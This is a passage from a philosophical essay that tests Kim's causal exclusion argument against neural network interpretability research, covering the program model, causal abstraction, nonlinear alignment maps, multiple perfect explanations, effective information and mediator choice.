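A more serious difficulty is that every effect has a perfectly proportional cause, namely the system's being in one of the states that lead to it. For the readout, those states form a simple region on one side of a line. For the French continuation of a real model, the corresponding set of activation vectors could have almost any shape, and a French reading above 2 would match it only roughly. Strict proportionality would favor that set over the feature, but the resulting explanation would be nearly empty, since it would amount to saying that the model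 continued in French because it was in a state that makes it continue in French. A defender can reply that the French reading is almost as proportional and much more informative, because we can compute it without running the later layers. That seems right, but it requires weighing proportionality against informativeness, and Yablo's standard doesn't specify how to do that.

Some philosophers have used causal inference to defend Kim's position. Stern and Eva examine one such argument, by Alexander Gebharter, which uses causal graphs, or diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers leave out any arrow that the probabilities don't require. Once we know that the layer is at (3, 1), learning that its sum exceeds 3 tells us nothing more about the readout, so the arrow from the sum is unnecessary and the sum is not a cause. Stern and Eva reply that the usual rules are for variables that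 are distinct in space and time and that we can manipulate separately. If we applied those rules to a person's brain state and psychological state, we would have to conclude that one causes the other, because the two are correlated. Gebharter extends the rules to allow for supervenience, but Stern and Eva think his conclusion then depends on contentious assumptions about which variables belong together in a graph.

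Rotated bases give another reason for doubt. If one graph contains both the full list of neurons and the full list of features, the rule lets us delete the arrow from either list, but not both, so we can again use the exclusion argument against either the neurons or the features.

### The program model

Before List and Menzies, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a different defence of higher-level causes. They compare a higher-level property to a computer program, which ensures that a result comes about without itself doing the electrical work. In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit (2017) says that a higher-level property *programs* for an effect if its actual realizer brings about a realizer of the effect, and any other possible realizer at that level would have done so too. A property makes a difference if it programs for the effect and its absence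 programs for the absence of the effect.

At (3, 1), the two requirements come apart as follows.

| Property of the layer | Does its presence program for firing? | Does its absence program for not firing? |
|---|---|---|
| Being exactly at (3, 1) | Yes | No: (2.9, 1.1) also makes the readout fire |
| Sum above 3.5 | Yes | No: a sum of 3.4 is enough |
| Sum above 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Sum above 1 | No: a sum of 2 is too small | Yes |

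The last row shows that Pettit's definition of difference-making is stricter than a literal reading of List and Menzies's conditions. Among situations where the sum exceeds 1, those most like the actual one have a sum of about 4, and the readout fires in them. A sum above 1 therefore meets List and Menzies's conditions, even though the readout would not fire for many such sums.

Pettit argues that programming alone answers Kim more simply than difference-making does. Kim's argument treats the exact state and the sum as competing for the same causal role. On the program model they have different roles, because the exact state produces the firing and the sum's exceeding 3 ensures that some state or other will produce it. This doesn't favour one level, since the exact vector also programs for the firing, whatever voltages realize it on a particular chip.

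The chapter *Playing Pong with the Mind?* objects that the program model counts some relationships as causal when they are not. In the video game Pong, a ball on the screen seems to bounce off a paddle, but the machine calculates both images from stored numbers, and the image of the paddle does not affect the image of the ball. The chapter argues that the model still counts the relationship between the two images as causal.

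The two-neuron layer gives a similar case. Suppose its activations are ReLU outputs, so neither is negative. If f2 exceeds 2.2, the first neuron must exceed the second by more than 3.1, so their sum must exceed 3. A high f2 therefore guarantees that the readout fires, and f2 programs for the firing. But the readout depends on the sum, not on f2. Moving the layer from (4, 0.5) to (3.8, 0.7) lowers f2 from 2.47 to 2.19 but leaves the sum at 4.5, so the readout still fires.

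Pettit's fuller notion of difference-making excludes f2, since the readout can fire without a high f2. The program model seems to need that extra requirement to identify causes, and not merely properties that carry useful information about effects, but adding it removes some of the model's advantage in simplicity.

### Causal abstraction

Difference-making tests one property against one effect. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a test for whole descriptions. They start with two causal models, L for the low level and H for the high level, each a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. A map τ turns states of L into states of H, and a map ω turns interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

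τ(the result of running L under i) = the result of running H under ω(i).

We can intervene on the low-level model, run it, and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the high-level model. If both procedures always give the same high-level state, the interventions commute with the translation map.

For the readout, let H have one variable that is "yes" when the sum exceeds 3 and another for whether the readout fires. Setting the neurons to (1, 1) translates into setting the first variable to "no". The sum in the low-level model is then 2, and the readout doesn't fire in either model. The routes agree for every other setting too, so H passes.

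This example is a constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, so two high-level variables can't share a neuron. If we add a variable for whether n1 is larger than n2, no such grouping exists, because both high-level variables depend on both neurons. We can solve this by first recoding the neurons as f1 and f2, then assigning f1 to one high-level variable and f2 to the other. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this abstraction under translation, where a translation is a reversible recoding of the variables. They propose that a system implements a computation if the computation is an abstraction of the system under some translation from a permitted class.

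Trained networks often need the translation. In one experiment, a network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural method is to judge each pair separately and then compare the judgments. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers looked for groups of neurons corresponding to these intermediate judgments and found none, but they found the judgments after rotating a hidden layer.

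The theory's low level is whichever model we choose as L. Geiger, Harding and Icard state that implementation relates two mathematical models, so a claim about a brain or a chip has to begin with a causal model of it. Geiger and colleagues give the example of computer hardware that operates on bits as the detailed model and the assembly code it runs as the less detailed one. Neurons can be the high level relative to the chip and the low level relative to features. Geiger and colleagues also show that composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation, so every description in such a chain can be correct. When the map between two models is reversible, as with a rotation, they regard the models as equivalent descriptions of the same causal set-up.

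So the theory represents one-way dependence precisely, through maps that lose detail, but it doesn't determine at which level the causing happens. Kim could accept every equation in it and maintain that the high-level variables only track the low-level ones and cause nothing themselves. An interventionist, who holds that causing an effect means making a difference to it under intervention, would answer that a high-level variable is a cause if setting it has reliable results. This reply depends on what counts as setting a variable, and translations allow a very wide range of operations to count.

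Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example that challenges the reply. A circuit for the puzzle computes the whole answer in one step and copies it to the output. It also records whether the first pair match, but nothing uses the record. We can define a new variable that is "yes" when the record agrees with the answer, which happens exactly when the second pair match. If we describe the circuit with the record and the new variable, leaving out the original answer, we get the two-step method, in which the output depends on a judgment about each pair. The record is then a cause of the output, even though nothing in the original circuit uses it.

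The circuit passes the test because of how we intervene on it. To change the record while holding the new variable fixed, we also have to change the answer, just as we have to change both neurons to set f1 while holding f2 fixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that the circuit does implement the two-step method, and they attribute the feeling that it doesn't to our standards for good *explanations*. But if the same kind of intervention works for every variable, we learn little about causes from a circuit passing the test.

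### How permissive the maps can be

It very nearly does work for every variable, according to Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that, if we allow any reversible map at each layer, a network that solves a task is abstracted by *any* algorithm for the task. They restrict the interventions to values that the variables could take on some input, and make five assumptions:

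- One could in principle list all the inputs, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the middle assumptions. Because each activation vector identifies its input, a flexible enough map can calculate from the vector what value any variable in the algorithm would have had. Because every output is produced by some vector, the map can also turn the result of any intervention into a vector that produces the output the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly give different inputs different activation vectors if activations are exact real numbers, but chips store activations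 with finite precision.

The proof shows that suitable maps exist, but not that anyone could find them, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds of map. The most restricted maps could only select neurons, linear maps could rotate the layer, and nonlinear maps were small neural networks that can run backwards. The researchers then ran a network on two inputs, copied the supposed value of a variable from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The percentage of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

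Sutter and colleagues used a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer for the puzzle with two pairs. Selecting neurons generally worked worst. Linear maps worked well in the early layers but much worse in the third, which would suggest that the intermediate judgments are no longer there. But nonlinear maps found them in every layer with almost perfect accuracy. They also reached more than 80 per cent in an untrained network with random weights. For one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers think that their nonlinear maps were too small for it.

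They repeated the test on Pythia language models with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then chooses a name. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but nonlinear maps could still align them with the algorithm, and the alignment was perfect in untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to succeed around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, while linear maps approached that accuracy only as the model improved.

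An untrained model has no mechanism for completing the sentence, so the map must have supplied one. When the researchers trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, as one would expect if it had learned the examples and not a general mechanism. These results count against unrestricted causal abstraction as a criterion, because a feature can pass the test in a network that doesn't use it, but they don't show that the network's causal structure is a matter of taste.

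### Whether linear maps are a principled limit

Requiring linear maps would exclude most of these artificial alignments. The requirement makes sense in a transformer because each layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix. The next layer can immediately use a quantity given by a linear formula, but it may be unable to compute one that needs an elaborate nonlinear formula. Neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb when they look for information that one brain area can easily read from another.

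But several layers together can compute nonlinear functions, so information that isn't available to the next layer may be available to a later one. Sutter and colleagues see no prior reason to expect a nonlinear system to encode everything linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol's identity and its length encodes the symbol's position. They know of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though that may partly reflect where people have looked.

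The success of linear maps can't by itself establish which level is the cause. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to favour linear encoding because linear maps tracked the model's own progress, but they admit that they can't formally justify the inference. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. A researcher who allows only neurons also assumes that the neuron basis is special, and one who allows linear maps assumes that every rotation is legitimate, so neither can present that assumption as a result without circular reasoning.

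Geiger, Harding and Icard propose judging maps by whether they help predict what a system will do in new cases. A child who compares shapes and facial expressions by the two-step method should also be able to compare arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. Similarly, a map that identifies a mechanism should work for names it was not trained on. They cite Jing Huang and others (2025), who found that variables identified with linear maps helped predict how models behaved on unfamiliar versions of a task. This predictive success is a better reason to use linear maps than mathematical convenience, but it makes linearity a working hypothesis that could fail for some networks or tasks. Linearity also permits all rotations, so it doesn't give neurons any priority.

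### More than one perfect explanation

Restricting the maps to neurons doesn't lead to a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to search almost exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first looked for subnetworks that do the task alone, and found 85 that did it perfectly. Then they asked which logic gate each neuron in a subnetwork could be computing, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and the other checks for "B without A" or "A without B". Both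 algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention, with 159 different mappings in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted subnetwork. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which performs many tasks, has fewer alternative explanations, but nobody can run the same search on one.

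Méloux and colleagues call these explanations incompatible because they posit different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But many of them could be true together as claims about causes. The same three activations can determine both whether at least one input is 1 and whether A is 1 and B is 0, and changing either fact can change the output. The explanations conflict only if each is meant to be the *only* correct account of how the network computes XOR. The findings therefore count against treating a successful alignment as proof that one has found the network's real variables, but not against the existence of higher-level causes.

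### Choosing a grain by measuring causal structure

A criterion that measured the system's own causal structure would not require us to judge maps or explanations. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed one, *effective information*, in 2013. To calculate it, we set a system to each of its possible states equally often and measure how much information, in bits, the effect carries about which state we set. We then group the states and repeat the calculation for the groups. If the groups have more effective information, Hoel calls this causal emergence and takes the coarser scale to be the one at which the causal structure is strongest.

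Suppose each of the two neurons can take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Of the 16 possible states, six have a sum above 3 and make the readout fire. Setting all 16 equally often gives 0.95 bits. If we instead group the states by whether their sum is above 3, and set each group half the time, we get 1 bit, so the coarse description scores slightly higher. This result doesn't depend on the choice of basis, because the 16 states are the same whether we label them by neuron values or feature values.

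But the size of the advantage depends on which states we count as possible. If each neuron can take any whole-number value up to 10, nearly every state makes the readout fire, and the effective information of the exact states drops to 0.41 bits, while the coarse description still has 1 bit. The readout responds to (3, 1) exactly as before, and it is hard to see why counting states such as (9, 8) as possible should affect what caused the firing at (3, 1).

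The comparison also changes how often we set each exact state. In the 16-state example, setting each group half the time means setting each of the six firing states one time in 12 and each of the other ten one time in 20. Setting the exact states with those frequencies also gives 1 bit. Hoel can reply that treating the groups equally is the fair test at the coarse level, because someone working at that level has no reason to prefer one group to the other. But if we use the best frequencies for each level, the exact states always give at least as much information as groups of them, because setting a group means setting exact states in some proportion. Descriptions seem to score higher on this measure when they divide up the possibilities conveniently, and although that is useful in a description, it is a strange thing to require of a cause.

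Tononi's integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, leads in the opposite direction. It is built on a quantity, Φ ("phi"), that measures how far the causal structure of a set of units exceeds that of its parts taken separately. When candidate sets overlap, or the same units can be described at several grains, only the candidate with the highest Φ counts as a single entity. Tononi calls this requirement *exclusion*. Like Kim's principle, it does not allow the same causal powers to count twice.

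In integrated information theory, the units must be physical things that one can manipulate and observe, so a computer's causal structure is that of its hardware, whatever program it runs. Tononi and colleagues have argued that a computer could simulate a highly integrated system step by step while its own circuits formed many small, separate entities. Neurons, vectors and features would then not be candidates, because none of them is a physical part of a GPU. Building a chip with a permanent physical unit for each neuron would only partly change this, because a strictly feedforward network has a Φ of zero as a whole.

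That last consequence makes Φ a poor guide to what caused the French word. A strictly forward circuit has effects, and engineers can trace them from one component to the next. Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that Φ determines what exists as a unified entity, and that parts of a system without Φ can still affect one another. But then a low Φ gives no reason to deny that a French reading has causal influence. Nor could anyone calculate Φ for a GPU, because there are far too many ways to divide its components.

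Effective information tends to favour coarse descriptions, and integrated information theory favours hardware, but both have to start from a list of units and their possible states. Whether the units are neurons or transistors, we can then ask whether groups of their states score higher than the individual states.

### Letting the question decide

Researchers who study neural networks mostly don't look for a single correct level. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units these researchers use, called mediators because they lie on the causal path from input to output. To test a mediator, they run the model normally, then run it again with the mediator set to a different value. The difference between the two outputs is the mediator's indirect effect.

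Each kind of mediator has practical advantages and drawbacks. There are few whole layers, so even slow methods can test them all, but finding that a layer matters reveals little about how. Single neurons are more precise, and researchers can still test each one, but many respond to several unrelated things. There are too many groups of neurons to search exhaustively, since n neurons form 2ⁿ groups. Directions are often easier to interpret, but there are infinitely many, and researchers must fit weights that aren't part of the original network to find one. Nonlinear mediators could capture more, but few people have studied them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the choice of mediator should depend on the purpose of the study.

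Like other counterfactual tests, the indirect effect can miss a cause that has a backup. When researchers switch off one attention head, later heads sometimes compensate, so the output hardly changes. The head then appears to have no effect, although it may have had one in the original run. Using directions instead of heads as mediators doesn't remove this problem, because the network could also compensate for the loss of a direction.

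Kim could object that he asked which property was responsible for an effect, while the survey explains which properties are convenient to study. A falling barometer is convenient for predicting storms, but it doesn't cause them. The analogy is imperfect, because adjusting a mediator changes the model's output, while adjusting a barometer doesn't change the weather. Kim would answer that we adjust a French reading only by adjusting the numbers in the layer. That is true, but we also adjust those numbers only by adjusting voltages, so his answer applies equally to neurons.

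The pragmatic view has two versions, with different consequences for Kim's argument. Suppose one person asks why the model continued in French instead of English, and another asks why it gave a certain word a probability of 0.731 instead of 0.729. The French reading is a good answer to the first question, and the exact activations are a good answer to the second. On one version, good answers are only useful ways of organizing information. Kim can accept both answers and still hold that one property did all the causing, so this version does not answer his argument. On the other version, both answers are true statements about what caused what. The strong exclusion principle is then false, because the exact activations were sufficient for the French continuation and the French reading also caused it.

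Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic option mainly in terms of its usefulness for prediction and control. Geiger, Harding and Icard come closer to the causal version, because they hold that causal explanation consists in reliable intervention and that only the quality of the explanation depends on our purposes. Choosing the causal version means giving up Kim's principle. A survey of mediators can't justify that by itself, but it shows how much ordinary research we would have to reject if the principle were true, including nearly every claim that a particular neuron, head or direction affects what a model writes.
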